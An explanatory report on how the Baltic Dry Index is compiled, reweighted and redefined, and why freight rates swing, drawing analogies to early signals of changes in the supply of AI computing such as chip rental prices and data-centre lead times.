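# The Baltic Dry Index and early warning of changes in the supply of AI computing

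## Background: freight rates, leading indicators and the supply of AI computing

The Baltic Dry Index (BDI) measures the cost of hiring ships that carry dry bulk, meaning unpackaged solid cargo such as iron ore, coal and grain. The Baltic Exchange, a London membership organisation for the shipping trade, publishes it every working day. The index dates from 1985, and the Baltic Exchange's *Circular 51/17 BDI* (2017) describes it as a "barometer of the dry cargo market". Economists and journalists often treat it as an early sign of where the world economy is heading.

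People who follow artificial intelligence also need early warning of changes in the supply of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. That supply depends on a long chain of factories, building sites and power lines, and reliable figures for its growth arrive late. Prices, shipments, construction and power contracts might together give earlier notice, much as freight rates are supposed to do for trade. The usual objection is that no single actor controls the physical flows that freight rates reflect, while a few firms dominate AI computing.

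### Dry bulk shipping and the daily index

Dry bulk made up 36% of seaborne trade in 2023, up from 27% in 2000, according to United Nations statistics in DevelopmentAid's *Shipping data*. Crude oil's share fell from 29% to 18% over the same years. Iron ore is the largest dry bulk cargo. AXSMarine's *another record year for dry bulk flows in 2025* puts seaborne iron ore shipments that year at 1.71 billion tonnes, of which Australia shipped 945 million and Brazil 391 million. China was the dominant customer, buying 1.28 billion tonnes, about three quarters of the total.

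The index covers three classes of ship. Capesizes, the largest, typically have a deadweight (the total weight a ship can carry) of 130,000 to 210,000 tonnes. The Baltic Exchange lists only iron ore, coal and bauxite as their cargoes. They are named after the Cape of Good Hope and Cape Horn, which they had to round because they were too big for the major canals. Panamaxes, of roughly 65,000 to 80,000 tonnes, carry ore, coal and grain. Supramaxes, of 52,000 to 60,000 tonnes, have their own cranes, so they can work in ports with little equipment and take cargoes such as cement, fertiliser and steel.

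A charterer is a party that hires a ship. Charterers include mining companies, steel mills, power companies, grain traders, and operators, who hire ships to carry other people's cargo. Under a voyage charter, the charterer pays a price per tonne for one trip and the shipowner covers the fuel. Under a time charter, the charterer pays a daily rate for the ship and buys the fuel. The Business Times' *Baltic Exchange Shipping Insights* (2026) gives both kinds of price for the first week of December 2026. Shipping iron ore from Western Australia to China cost about $15.50 a tonne for much of the week, or some $2.6 million for a cargo of 170,000 tonnes. By the Friday, the average daily rate for a Capesize was $48,064.

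The BDI is a weighted average of daily rates across the three ship classes, scaled to give an index in points. On 25 November 2026 it stood at 3,107 points, its highest since 2 October (Maritime Logistics Professional, *Baltic Index Hits Two-Month High, Rates Rise Across Vessels*, 2026). The points have no unit, so a value is meaningful only when compared with the values for other days.

The index is based on shipbrokers' estimates rather than a record of completed sales. The Baltic Exchange's *Guide to Market Benchmarks* (2025) explains that shipping contracts are private, that nobody has to report them and that many go unreported. The Exchange therefore asks a panel of independent shipbroking firms to judge the going rate on each standard route, and averages their answers. According to the guide, there is no independently verifiable "right" or "wrong" rate. Shipowners and charterers still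 settle contracts against these figures, and traders use some of them to settle bets on future freight rates, so these users have money at stake in the figures' accuracy.

### Leading indicators and nowcasts

Economists classify data series by when they turn. A leading indicator tends to turn before the thing it is used to predict; permits for new houses, for instance, come before construction. A coincident indicator, such as industrial production, turns at about the same time as the economy. A lagging indicator turns afterwards, as unemployment often does, because firms are slow to dismiss and rehire workers. A nowcast is an estimate of the current value of something whose official figure is not yet out, so a coincident series can be used for one if it is published quickly.

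Freight rates are available the same day, whereas official statistics take weeks or months. The US government releases its first estimate of quarterly gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends and then revises it. US industrial production figures come out around the middle of the following month, and the euro area's take about six weeks. World trade totals can take much longer. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN body that compiles them, released its tonnage figure for 2025 in an update that Global Issues' *Maritime trade stagnates amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2026) covered on 26 November 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended.

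The BDI's speed would be enough to make it useful for a nowcast, but the case for calling it a leading indicator is that it covers an early part of production. *The Baltic Dry Index, 1985-2022* argues that the index concerns the early stages of commodity chains, when firms are still procuring and transforming raw materials. The standard routes show how much notice this could give. The Exchange's rate for ore from Brazil to China is for a ship that will load 20 to 30 days after the index date, and the round voyage takes 80 to 90 days. Ore shipped at today's rate therefore reaches a Chinese port roughly two months from now, and a mill still has to make steel from it. The notice is shorter for Australian ore, which loads 12 to 17 days after the index date and has less far to travel. Whether the index has actually led the economy has to be checked against its record.

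### Price and quantity

A freight rate is the price of moving a tonne of cargo or hiring a ship for a day. The BDI contains no quantities, such as the number of tonnes moved, although commentators often treat a rise in it as if more goods must be moving.

Freight rates and cargo volumes can behave very differently. The average Capesize rate rose from $43,012 to $48,064 a day, or nearly 12%, between Tuesday 1 December and Friday 4 December 2026, whereas seaborne iron ore shipments grew 1.4% in all of 2025, according to AXSMarine. Freight rates swing this much because the number of ships available in a given ocean can hardly change within a week, so a few extra cargoes make charterers bid against each other.

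Knowing both price and quantity helps to distinguish changes in demand from changes in supply. If both rise, demand has probably grown, and if both fall, it has probably weakened. If the price rises while the quantity falls, something has probably restricted supply, such as a closed canal. A falling price with a rising quantity suggests that capacity has grown faster than demand. Supply and demand can also change at the same time. UNCTAD attributes the easing of dry bulk rates in early 2025 to both subdued industrial activity and growth of the fleet, so the fall was only partly a sign of a weaker world economy.

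Quantities are also hard to interpret, partly because the result depends on what is counted. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the tonnage shipped by sea grew 2.2% in 2024, while tonne-miles, which multiply each tonne by the distance it travels, grew 5.9%, the fastest since 2011. Tonne-miles grew faster because ships were taking longer routes to avoid the Red Sea, and UNCTAD reads the jump as a sign of fragile supply chains rather than strong trade. For grain, tonnage rose 1.8% that year but tonne-miles fell 0.7%. Tonne-miles matter more to a shipowner, since a longer voyage ties up a ship for longer, but only the tonnes matter to a steel mill or a baker.

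Higher iron ore imports also don't always mean more steel production. China takes 74% of the world's iron ore shipments, according to the trade publication Marine Link, and its imports rose in 2025 while its domestic mining fell 3%. Some of the extra imported ore replaced Chinese ore instead of adding to steel production.

Official quantities also change after publication. The 2025 review gave a total of 12.72 billion tonnes for 2024. The November 2026 update gave 12.3 billion tonnes for 2025 and reported this as an increase of 1.9%, but a 1.9% increase on the earlier total would be almost 13 billion. UNCTAD must have changed its data or its definition in between, and a forecaster who compared the two totals would have wrongly concluded that trade fell.

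In AI computing, the closest equivalent to a freight rate is the hourly price of renting an AI chip. Measures of quantity include chips shipped and megawatts of data-centre power connected. Rental prices can fall during a boom if the supply of chips grows faster than demand. Counting chips has the same weakness as counting tonnes, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its performance relative to the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

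### The compute supply chain

The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia leads the market, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Engineers decide on the architecture, simulate it, and send the finished layout to a manufacturer, which makes test chips before volume production.

Wafer fabrication comes next. A factory prints hundreds of circuits onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer, in many hundreds of steps. The Taiwanese company TSMC does this for nearly all the leading AI chips. Three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a common base with fine wiring. A shortage of either memory or packaging limits the supply of finished chips, however many wafers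 the factory makes.

Server assemblers, most of them Taiwanese, fit the packaged chips onto boards and build the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network links. The racks go to data centres, many owned by hyperscalers (the few very large cloud companies that build for themselves and for customers) and others by neoclouds (smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips). A data centre needs a building, cooling equipment, transformers and a grid connection, for which the local utility may have to build substations or lines. Once the racks are running, the owner or a tenant uses them to train new models or serve existing ones to users.

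The lead times below are approximate. A scarce part can lengthen any of them, and the fastest projects beat them.

| Stage | Approximate lead time, late 2026 | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 2 to 3 years | start of a new design to volume production |
| Wafer fabrication | 3 to 5 months | blank wafer to finished wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | 5 to 6 months | blank wafer to tested stack |
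| Advanced packaging | 1 to 3 months | finished wafer to packaged chip |
| Server assembly | 1 to 3 months | packaged chip to delivered rack |
| Data-centre building | 1 to 3 years | start of work to first usable hall |
| Grid connection | 2 to 7 years | application to full supply, for a large site |
| Use | days to weeks for serving; months for a large training run | working cluster to first result |

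Adding capacity at a stage of the supply chain takes far longer than moving a product through that stage. A wafer spends a few months in a chip factory, but the factory takes two to four years to build and equip.

Many of these stages overlap, so their lead times cannot simply be added together. A wafer that enters production in December 2026 could be a packaged chip by early summer 2027, part of a delivered rack by late summer, and in use in the autumn. The data hall must be ready by then, so builders probably broke ground in 2025 or earlier, and the developer may have applied for power in 2023. The site and its power supply therefore often leave a public trace before the chips do, even though they are the last links in the physical chain. An application for power gives the longest notice but is the least certain sign of new computing capacity, since a developer can abandon a site long before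 buying any chips for it. A wafer order gives less than a year's notice, but the capacity is much more likely to follow.

### Three changes to detect

AI scaling here means growth in the compute used to train and run AI models. A forecaster would want early notice if that growth sped up or slowed down, or if compute shifted between countries or owners.

A slowdown is hard to see in the total stock of compute. Suppose the stock has been doubling every year and growth then drops to 50% a year. Three months later, the stock is still rising and is only about 7% smaller than it would have been, a gap that a rough estimate could easily miss. But the compute added during those three months is about 44% less than it would have been. Shipments and new orders should therefore show a slowdown well before estimates of the total do, and cancelled building projects might show it even earlier.

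Extra wafers don't increase the supply of AI computing without matching increases in memory, packaging and electricity, so a surge at one stage may mean only that stocks are building up before the next. Evidence of a speed-up is stronger when several stages expand together. A jump in rental prices alone would be ambiguous, because either a shortage of chips or a surge in demand could cause it.

A shift between countries or owners may not change world totals or average prices. World grain shipments rose 13% in the first part of 2026, according to Marine Link's *Grain Shipments Strong, but Weakness on the Horizon* (2026), but US shipments to China rose 137% as relations improved. Imports into the Persian Gulf fell 49% after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, while the wider Middle East and North Africa took 18% more, some of it through Saudi ports on the Red Sea. Nobody could have worked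 out either change from the world total. In the same way, if a hyperscaler in one country took over chips that a neocloud in another had ordered, the world rental price might not change, and only records of who bought the chips and where they went would show the shift.

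## How the Baltic Dry Index is calculated and redefined

The Baltic Exchange calculated the BDI of 3,107 points on 25 November 2026 from shipbrokers' estimates of daily hire on 21 routes, which it averaged and combined using fixed weights. The Exchange has changed the ships, routes and weights several times since 1985, most recently in January 2026, so the same number of points can represent different freight rates in different years.

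### Standard ships and routes

Ships for hire differ in size, age, fuel consumption and contract terms. To get comparable figures, the Baltic Exchange describes one standard ship for each class and asks brokers what that ship would earn. The standard Capesize has a deadweight of 182,000 tonnes, is at most ten years old, and burns 52 tonnes of fuel a day when it sails loaded at 14 knots. The standard Panamax has a deadweight of 82,500 tonnes, and the standard Supramax has a deadweight of 63,500 tonnes and four cranes. The Exchange models these ships on modern designs, so they are larger than many older ships in the same classes. Fuel consumption affects the daily rate because a time charterer buys the fuel and will pay more for a ship that needs less of it.

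A route description gives where and when the charterer takes over the ship, roughly how long the hire lasts, and the area where the charterer returns the ship. On the Capesize route across the Pacific, for example, the charterer takes over the ship at Qingdao in northern China 3 to 10 days after the index date and returns it in China or Japan after 35 to 45 days. Other routes use later dates. On one Panamax route, the ship loads its cargo 30 to 35 days after the index date, on a trip that starts at Singapore, goes by way of the Atlantic and ends in East Asia after 90 to 105 days. One day's BDI therefore combines rates for hires that begin within days with rates for cargoes that load about a month later.

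All 21 routes are time-charter routes. The Exchange also publishes prices per tonne for shipping ore from Brazil and Australia to China, but the BDI formula does not include them. They can still influence the index, because brokers use them as evidence when estimating daily rates.

Under its rules, the Exchange looks for routes with steady trade, normally at least two voyages a week, and enough accurately reported deals for brokers to work from. It avoids routes that close for part of the year, such as those on the Great Lakes. Where possible, it avoids trades that one or a few firms dominate, a condition that would be hard to meet in AI computing.

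### The brokers' estimates

The firms that supply the estimates, called panellists, must be active shipbrokers in the markets they report on. Shipowners and charterers cannot serve, and the Exchange will not appoint a broker that depends on very few clients, since those clients may gain or lose money from the published figure. The Exchange normally wants at least five panellists before it starts a route and does not normally publish a rate with fewer than four. It keeps each firm's estimates and the routes each firm reports on confidential.

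Panellists submit their Capesize estimates between 10:30 and 10:45 London time, and the Exchange publishes the Capesize figures at 11:00. Panellists then submit estimates for the two smaller classes between 12:30 and 12:45, and the Exchange publishes those figures with the BDI at 13:00.

A panellist starts from recent fixtures (concluded hires) and from negotiations still in progress, which can be more up to date. The panellist also considers how many ships are available and how many cargoes need one. Hardly any deal will match the standard ship and route exactly, so the panellist must estimate what the deal would have been worth on the standard terms. The real ship may be older or less efficient than the standard one. The charterer may have taken it over in a more convenient port, or hired it for an unusually long time. Each difference calls for a premium or discount, and the guide leaves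 the amount to the panellist's judgement.

The place where the hire begins can make a particularly large difference. Suppose a Capesize is in Qingdao and a charterer needs it in Western Australia. Under the standard route, the charterer would start paying at Qingdao. In practice the two sides may agree that payment starts only when the ship reaches Australia, so the owner bears the cost of sailing there empty and asks for a higher daily rate in return. Shipping people call an empty voyage a ballast leg, and the charterer sometimes pays a lump sum towards it, known as a ballast bonus. The guide gives a formula for converting such a deal to a round voyage:

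**Equivalent daily rate = (net daily hire × days on hire + ballast bonus − cost of the ballast leg) ÷ (ballast days + days on hire)**

The net hire is what remains after commission, and the panellist adds the commission back at the end. In an invented but plausible example, a ship is hired at $60,000 a day for 25 days, with no ballast bonus and a 5% commission. The owner receives $57,000 a day, or $1,425,000. Before the hire begins, the ship sails empty for 12 days and burns 29 tonnes of fuel a day at $550 a tonne, which costs $191,400. The remaining $1,233,600, spread over all 37 days, comes to $33,341 a day, and adding back the commission gives about $35,100. A panellist who entered the headline rate of $60,000 would overstate the market by about 70%.

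Even this calculation requires judgement about fuel prices, bad weather and the length of the voyage, so two competent brokers could get different answers. Under the guide, such deals are persuasive evidence, but panellists do not have to follow them. When most deals are priced per tonne, a panellist can likewise work out the daily earnings those prices imply.

Panellists should ignore movements in the freight derivatives market that have no connection with the ships they are assessing. This makes the index less likely to reflect bets on its own future value. They should also ignore how long a ship has been waiting for work, and they need not ask about the motives behind a genuine, properly reported deal.

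When a route has no deals for a while, panellists have to estimate its rate from the wider market. If the trade does not recover, the Exchange may change the route. In April 2026, after the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, it proposed letting panellists consider loading ports outside the Gulf for all its Middle East benchmarks (Maritime Logistics Professional, *Baltic Exchange Considers Amending Methodology for Middle East Benchmarks*, 2026). None of the BDI's 21 routes starts in the Gulf, but a similar disruption could lead the Exchange to change one of them.

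### Checking and averaging the estimates

Assessors, who are employees of the Exchange, check the estimates before publication. Software flags any estimate outside the range set for its route, and the assessors compare the estimates with reported deals and other market information. They pay particular attention to routes with few deals and to panellists who seem careless. If an estimate looks wrong, an assessor contacts the panellist, who can correct or defend it. Assessors cannot order a panellist to change a figure.

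The rate for the route is the simple average of all the accepted estimates, including the highest and lowest, which the compilers of some other benchmarks discard. If five panellists put a rate at $44,000, $45,000, $45,000, $46,000 and $50,000, the average is $46,000, whereas dropping the two extremes would give $45,333. One unusual estimate therefore always affects the route's rate, but the later stages of the calculation reduce its effect on the BDI. On a panel of five, a firm that raises its estimate for the Pacific Capesize route by $1,000 raises the route's rate by $200 and the BDI by 2.8 points.

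The guide requires every panellist to submit an estimate on every reporting day except local holidays, so that assessors can never "cherry-pick" the rates that go into the average. However, an assessor can exclude an estimate if the panellist cannot explain the reasoning behind it, according to *Introducing Operational Benching* (Issa, 2025). Issa, who works on quality control at the Exchange, also describes a monthly review that began in March 2025. A firm that performs badly on a route can be "benched", which means it keeps sending estimates but the Exchange leaves them out of the average. Only the firm and the Exchange know that it has been benched.

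The monthly review covers punctuality, missing estimates and the written comments that panellists send with their figures. It also uses three statistical measures:

- **Lagging** shows whether a panellist tends to move before or after the published rate. A firm that is often late may be relying on other people's news rather than taking part in negotiations.
- **Conformity** shows how close a panellist's estimates are to the average.
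- **Independence** shows how much a panellist relies on the published index. The Exchange predicts each firm's next estimate and compares the prediction with what the firm sends. If one firm is close to its prediction on a day when the others are not, it may simply be following the index.

The Exchange considers the three measures together because a firm that notices a change in the market first will be far from the average for a good reason. This is sensible, since penalising any disagreement would encourage panellists to copy the previous day's figure and make the index slower to reflect market changes. But the measures compare panellists only with one another and with the published index, so they would not reveal an error that all the panellists shared.

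Every quarter, an accounting firm recalculates the Baltic Exchange's benchmarks from the raw estimates in a separate system. PricewaterhouseCoopers also audits the Exchange's controls every year, and the Exchange has published the reports for 2025. These audits can establish that the Exchange followed its rules and did the arithmetic correctly, but not that a Capesize was really worth $45,000 a day. If someone finds an error after publication, the Exchange may correct the past figures, correct only future ones or leave the record unchanged, depending on how large the error is and how much money is at stake.

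### From daily rates to index points

The Exchange next calculates an average daily rate for each class, which it calls a time-charter average. The abbreviations are C5TC for Capesizes, P5TC for Panamaxes and S11TC for Supramaxes, and the number in each is the number of routes. The Capesize weights below come from the Baltic Exchange's *Circular 40/25* (2025) and the others from its guide. The last column shows each route's weight multiplied by the weight of its class.

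| Route | Weight in class average | Weight in BDI |
|---|---|---|
| Capesize: Atlantic round voyage | 15% | 6% |
| Capesize: Europe to China or Japan | 12.5% | 5% |
| Capesize: Pacific round voyage | 35% | 14% |
| Capesize: China to Brazil or West Africa and back | 25% | 10% |
| Capesize: East Asia to Europe | 12.5% | 5% |
| Panamax: Atlantic round voyage | 25% | 7.5% |
| Panamax: Europe to East Asia | 10% | 3% |
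| Panamax: Pacific round voyage | 25% | 7.5% |
| Panamax: East Asia to Europe | 10% | 3% |
| Panamax: Singapore to East Asia via the Atlantic | 30% | 9% |
| Supramax: 11 routes | 5% to 15% each | 1.5% to 4.5% each |

According to the guide, the route weights do not necessarily match actual trade flows or balance the world's regions perfectly. The Exchange chooses the weights in consultation with users of the averages.

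The formula for the BDI is:

**BDI = 0.1 × (0.4 × C5TC + 0.3 × P5TC + 0.3 × S11TC)**

The Exchange rounds the result to a whole number. The multiplier of 0.1 converts dollars per day into points. Each class also has its own index and multiplier, and dividing the index by the multiplier gives the average daily rate.

Press figures are therefore enough to reproduce the BDI for 25 November 2026. Maritime Logistics Professional gave the Capesize index as 5,014, the Supramax index as 1,814 and the average daily rate for a Panamax as $20,009. Dividing the Capesize index by its multiplier, 0.11026, gives an average daily rate of about $45,474. Dividing the Supramax index by its multiplier, 0.079112625, gives about $22,929.

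| Class | Average daily rate | Weight | Points in BDI | Share of BDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capesize | $45,474 | 40% | 1,819.0 | 58.5% |
| Panamax | $20,009 | 30% | 600.3 | 19.3% |
| Supramax | $22,929 | 30% | 687.9 | 22.1% |
| Total | | | 3,107.1 | |

After rounding, the total matches the published figure.

### The effective weight of each class

Capesizes have a weight of 40% but accounted for 58.5% of the index that day, because the formula adds up dollars per day and a Capesize cost about twice as much to hire as either of the smaller ships. A 10% rise in Capesize rates would have raised the BDI by 182 points (5.9%), while a 10% rise in Panamax rates would have raised it by 60 points (1.9%).

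These effective weights change with the rates. If all three classes cost the same to hire, the Capesize share would be 40%. If the Capesize average fell to $10,000 while the others stayed at their November levels, the share would drop to 24%. A given percentage change in Capesize rates therefore moves the BDI most when those rates are high compared with the others.

Daily changes can be broken down in the same way. The BDI rose by 39 points on 25 November. The Capesize average rose by $656, which contributed 26 points, and the Panamax average rose by $398, which contributed 12. Supramaxes added about one point. Capesizes accounted for two thirds of the increase, although Panamax rates rose faster in percentage terms, by 2.0% against 1.5%.

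The Exchange based the 40% Capesize weight on research into how much of the trade each class carries, and that share already reflects the greater size of a Capesize. Multiplying this weight by the hire of a whole ship counts the size twice. If the formula used the hire per tonne of deadweight instead, the Capesize share on 25 November would have been about 36%, and the Supramax share would have been the largest at 39%. Raising each of the three rates to the power of its weight and multiplying the results would also remove the effect. A 10% rise in Capesize rates would then increase the index by roughly 4% at any level of rates.

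Neither alternative is obviously better for everyone. The present formula is simple, and a trader can reproduce the index by holding contracts on the three averages in fixed amounts. But the BDI depends more on iron ore, the main Capesize cargo, than the published weights suggest, which matters to anyone who uses it as a measure of world trade.

### Changes from 1985 to 2018

The series starts at 1,000 points on 4 January 1985, according to *Shipping Market Information* (2026), a set of charts from the Japanese shipping company NYK. The Exchange first called it the Baltic Freight Index. The BDI replaced that index on 1 November 1999 and continued the series. The ships and the kinds of rate in the index have changed since 1985, so a value of 3,107 does not mean that hiring a ship costs 3.1 times what it did then.

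Until 2009 the BDI combined time-charter rates with voyage rates. From 1 July that year the Exchange used only time-charter averages and weighted Capesizes, Panamaxes, Supramaxes and the smaller Handysizes at 25% each. This changed how fuel prices affect the index. When oil prices rise, voyage rates tend to rise because they include the cost of fuel, whereas time-charter rates may fall.

The Exchange made the change largely to benefit traders. In *Change to BDI looks to boost derivatives trading*, an article from the time, Jeremy Penn, then its chief executive, said that each part of the new index already had a fairly active derivatives market. A bank that sold a contract on the BDI could now protect itself by buying contracts on the four averages. The shipbroker Duncan Dunn said this had been impossible under the old formula because nobody could trade the components individually. James Leake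 of the broker Icap doubted that the change would make the index easier for inexperienced investors to understand, and suspected that most people trading the BDI had never found out exactly what was in it.

The Baltic Exchange next changed the index in 2018. A study of the fleet, ship movements and cargo had put the shares of the dry bulk market at 40% for Capesizes, 25% each for Panamaxes and Supramaxes, and 10% for Handysizes. In its 2017 circular, the Exchange proposed to drop the Handysizes, which had the least active market, and split their 10% equally between the Panamaxes and Supramaxes. This gave the present weights of 40% for Capesizes and 30% each for Panamaxes and Supramaxes. The Exchange had planned to introduce them on 2 January but did so on 1 March, as PortNews' *Baltic Exchange applies changes to BDI* (2018) reported. The change was again partly intended to support trading.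 Stefan Albertijn, who chaired the council that advises on the indices, told PortNews that he was excited by the prospect of exchange-traded funds based on the BDI.

Both times the Exchange reassured users that the new index would closely follow the old one. It calculated a correlation of 0.99978 for the 2009 change and an R² of 0.99 for the 2018 change. R² is the square of the correlation, and a value of 1 would mean that a straight-line formula could convert one index exactly into the other. Even with such strong results, the level of the index could still jump. If one index were always 200 points above the other, their correlation would still be perfect. A high correlation over several years of large swings can also hide differences over a few weeks, which matter to users looking for an early warning.

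### The new Capesize in January 2026

Until the end of 2025, the standard Capesize had a deadweight of 180,000 tonnes and burned 62 tonnes of fuel a day when sailing loaded at 14 knots. The new ship is about 1% larger but burns 10 tonnes less a day, so a charterer should be willing to pay more for it. The Baltic Exchange also changed the route weights, raising the Pacific round voyage from 25% to 35% and cutting the Atlantic round voyage from 25% to 15%. The BDI has used the new Capesize average since 2 January 2026, according to the Exchange's *Circular 41/25* (2025).

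To prepare for the switch, the Exchange published rates for the old and new ships side by side from 2 January to 24 December 2025, a practice called dual reporting. The overlap showed how far apart the two averages were and let the Exchange splice the old and new series in two ways.

The first was a new multiplier for the Capesize index. Under the rule in the guide, the Exchange divides the existing index by the new average on each day of the overlap and takes the average of the results:

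**New multiplier = average of (existing index ÷ new time-charter average)**

Adjusting the multiplier is meant to keep the index at about the same level when the standard ship changes. The Capesize multiplier fell from 0.12058 to 0.11026, which offsets the new ship's higher dollar rates.

The second was a fixed differential for people who still needed the old average. Over the overlap, the new average was $3,503 a day higher than the old one. The Exchange stopped collecting rates for the old ship on 24 December 2025 and has since calculated the old average by subtracting $3,503 from the new one. Traders need the old average because it settles some of their forward freight agreements, which are contracts that pay out according to the average rate in a future month. The Baltic Exchange's *Circular 19/25* (2025) set 24 December 2026 as the last day of publication for the old average, but its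 *Circular 27/26* (2026) extended publication by a year. Clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of these contracts, plan to move the remaining ones to the new average in January 2028.

The Exchange kept the BDI's own multiplier at 0.1 when it made the switch, so an extra $3,503 in the Capesize average adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 3,503, or about 140 points, to the BDI. Subtracting about 140 points from a 2026 value makes it comparable with earlier ones. The jump also complicates statistical tests on a series that spans the switch.

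On 2 January 2026, the first day of the change, the BDI rose by 0.3% even though the Capesize index was in the middle of an eight-day fall, according to *Baltic Dry Index at Over 5-Month Low* (Carvalho, 2026). The BDI stood at 1,882. Without the 140 points added by the change of ship, it would have been about 1,742, roughly 7% lower than on the previous publication day.

The next working day, India Shipping News' *Baltic index at lowest in over five months on lower capesize* reported that the BDI had fallen to 1,851 on 5 January, its lowest since July 2025. Calculated the old way, the index would have been about 1,711, so the comparison with July understated how far rates had fallen.

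Press reports can also mislead anyone trying to reproduce the index. A Reuters report of 25 November 2026, carried by Maritime Logistics Professional, gave average Capesize earnings as $41,970 a day. This figure is for the old ship, and adding $3,503 gives the new average to within a dollar. Using $41,970 in the BDI formula produces about 2,967, which is 140 points too low. The Panamax figure in the same report needs no such correction.

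Even a small discrepancy can cost money. ICE Futures Europe's *Baltic Dry Index (BDI) Future* (2026) describes a contract worth $10 per index point. At 3,107 points, one contract is worth $31,070, and an error of 140 points would change that value by $1,400.

The fixed differential is only an approximation. The $3,503 deduction was 14.5% of the old-ship average on 5 January 2026 but only 8.3% on 25 November. An efficient ship's advantage depends on the price of fuel and the speed at which charterers want to sail, and the two sets of route weights also produce a gap that varies with the difference between Atlantic and Pacific rates.

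The multiplier and the differential agree only when the old-ship average is near $37,400 a day. Applying the old Capesize formula to the old-ship averages gives 2,912 points for 5 January, when the published index was 3,049, and 5,061 for 25 November, when it was 5,014. Panellists no longer report on the old ship, so nobody can check which method comes closer to what the old index would have been.

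The smaller classes have gone through similar changes. In each case the Exchange calculates the old ship's average by subtracting a fixed amount from the new ship's average.

| Class | Old standard ship | New standard ship | Daily deduction | End of old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capesize | 180,000 tonnes | 182,000 tonnes | $3,503 | 24 December 2027 |
| Panamax | 74,000 tonnes | 82,500 tonnes | $1,336 | 30 January 2026 |
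| Supramax | 58,000 tonnes | 63,500 tonnes | $2,034 | 29 January 2027 |

The Panamax date comes from the trade journal IBJ and the Supramax date from the Baltic Exchange's *Circular 38/26* (2026). The end date applies only to general publication, but the Exchange will still supply the old figures under licence.

A price index for AI chips needs the same kind of splice whenever a new chip replaces the one the index is based on. Dual reporting would work too, as long as both chips were on the rental market long enough to compare their prices. A fixed dollar deduction would be riskier than it is for ships, because the price gap between two generations of chips can change quickly as the older one loses value.

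## Why freight rates move: cargo demand, the fleet and delays

On 3 September 2026 the BDI rose by 157 points, or 4.7%, to 3,488, its highest level since October 2021, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Baltic Index Hits Almost Five-Year High* (2026). Capesizes accounted for about 145 of those points. Mines and farms cannot have increased their shipments by nearly as much overnight. Rates change much more than trade does because neither the number of ships nor the amount of cargo can change much at short notice.

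### Why small changes have large effects

A ship takes one to four years to build and works for about 25 years on average, according to *Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023), an Oxford study of the dry bulk industry. Almost all the ships that will compete for next month's cargoes therefore already exist. Owners can carry a little more cargo by sailing faster or putting off repairs, but not much more once nearly every ship is busy. Supply is more flexible when rates are low, because some owners will have laid up their ships (anchored them with a small crew until the market improves) and can return them to work when rates rise a little.

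Charterers don't cut back much when rates rise, because ore and coal have no cheaper way to cross an ocean and freight is usually a small part of what the buyer pays, though not for Brazilian iron ore. Iron ore futures in Singapore, which follow the price of ore delivered to China, were $98.75 a tonne in early September 2026, according to gCaptain's *Dry Bulk Shipping Rates Surge on Tight Capesize Vessel Supply* (2026). Shipping ore from Western Australia cost about $15.50 a tonne in early December, so a 20% rise in freight would add about $3 to the delivered price. Freight from Brazil was around $35 a tonne that week, according to The Business Times, which is more than a third of the September ore price.

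Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which owners increase the transport they offer when rates rise by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage change in the transport charterers want for the same rise. It is negative, so the formula below uses its absolute value.

Suppose demand grows by *g* per cent at the old rates, and rates then rise by *r* per cent. Charterers now want *g* − *d* × *r* per cent more transport than before, where *d* is the absolute demand elasticity. Owners offer *s* × *r* per cent more, where *s* is the supply elasticity. Rates stop rising when the two are equal, which gives *r* = *g* ÷ (*s* + *d*), or in words:

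**% change in rate ≈ % shift in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)**

With illustrative elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.15 for demand, a 5% increase in demand raises rates by 5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.15), or 20%. If many ships are idle and the supply elasticity is 1.0, the same increase raises rates by 5 ÷ (1.0 + 0.15), or about 4%. The same news can therefore have a far larger effect when the fleet is busy, although the formula is only accurate for small changes and the true elasticities are uncertain.

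A larger fleet lowers rates. If owners offer 5% more ships at any given rate and demand does not change, rates fall by about 20%. Delays that keep 5% of the fleet from working raise rates by about 20%.

| Change | Supply elasticity | Effect on rates | Effect on transport (tonne-miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows 5%, fleet busy | 0.1 | +20% | +2% |
| Demand grows 5%, many ships idle | 1.0 | +4% | +4% |
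| Fleet grows 5%, fleet busy | 0.1 | −20% | +3% |
| Delays remove 5% of a busy fleet | 0.1 | +20% | −3% |

A 20% rise in rates could therefore mean 2% more transport or 3% less, and nobody can tell which from the price alone. The same arithmetic applies to rented AI chips when nearly all of them are in use and new ones take a long time to arrive. In shipping, supply and demand also usually shift together. In *Measuring World Real Economic Activity*, the economist Hamilton points out that demand for shipping grows in most years as the world economy expands, while owners add ships and technology improves. Supply has usually grown faster, so shipping has become cheaper relative to other goods.

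### Speed, queues and distance

How much cargo a fleet can move also depends on how fast its ships sail. A ship's daily fuel consumption rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The Baltic Exchange's standard Capesize burns 52 tonnes a day loaded at 14 knots, so at 12 knots it would burn about 33. A passage that takes 30 days at 14 knots takes 35 at 12 knots and uses about 414 tonnes less fuel. With fuel at $550 a tonne, the saving is about $228,000, or $45,500 for each extra day at sea.

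Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if a day of the ship's time costs less than $45,500. Slow steaming, as the industry calls it, reduces the fleet's capacity when rates are low or fuel is expensive. A fleet that slows from 14 to 12 knots loses about a seventh of its carrying capacity at sea.

Queues at ports also reduce capacity. If every ship on an 80-day round voyage waits four extra days, the fleet completes about 5% fewer voyages a year. With the illustrative elasticities, that would raise rates by about 20% even if cargo demand did not increase.

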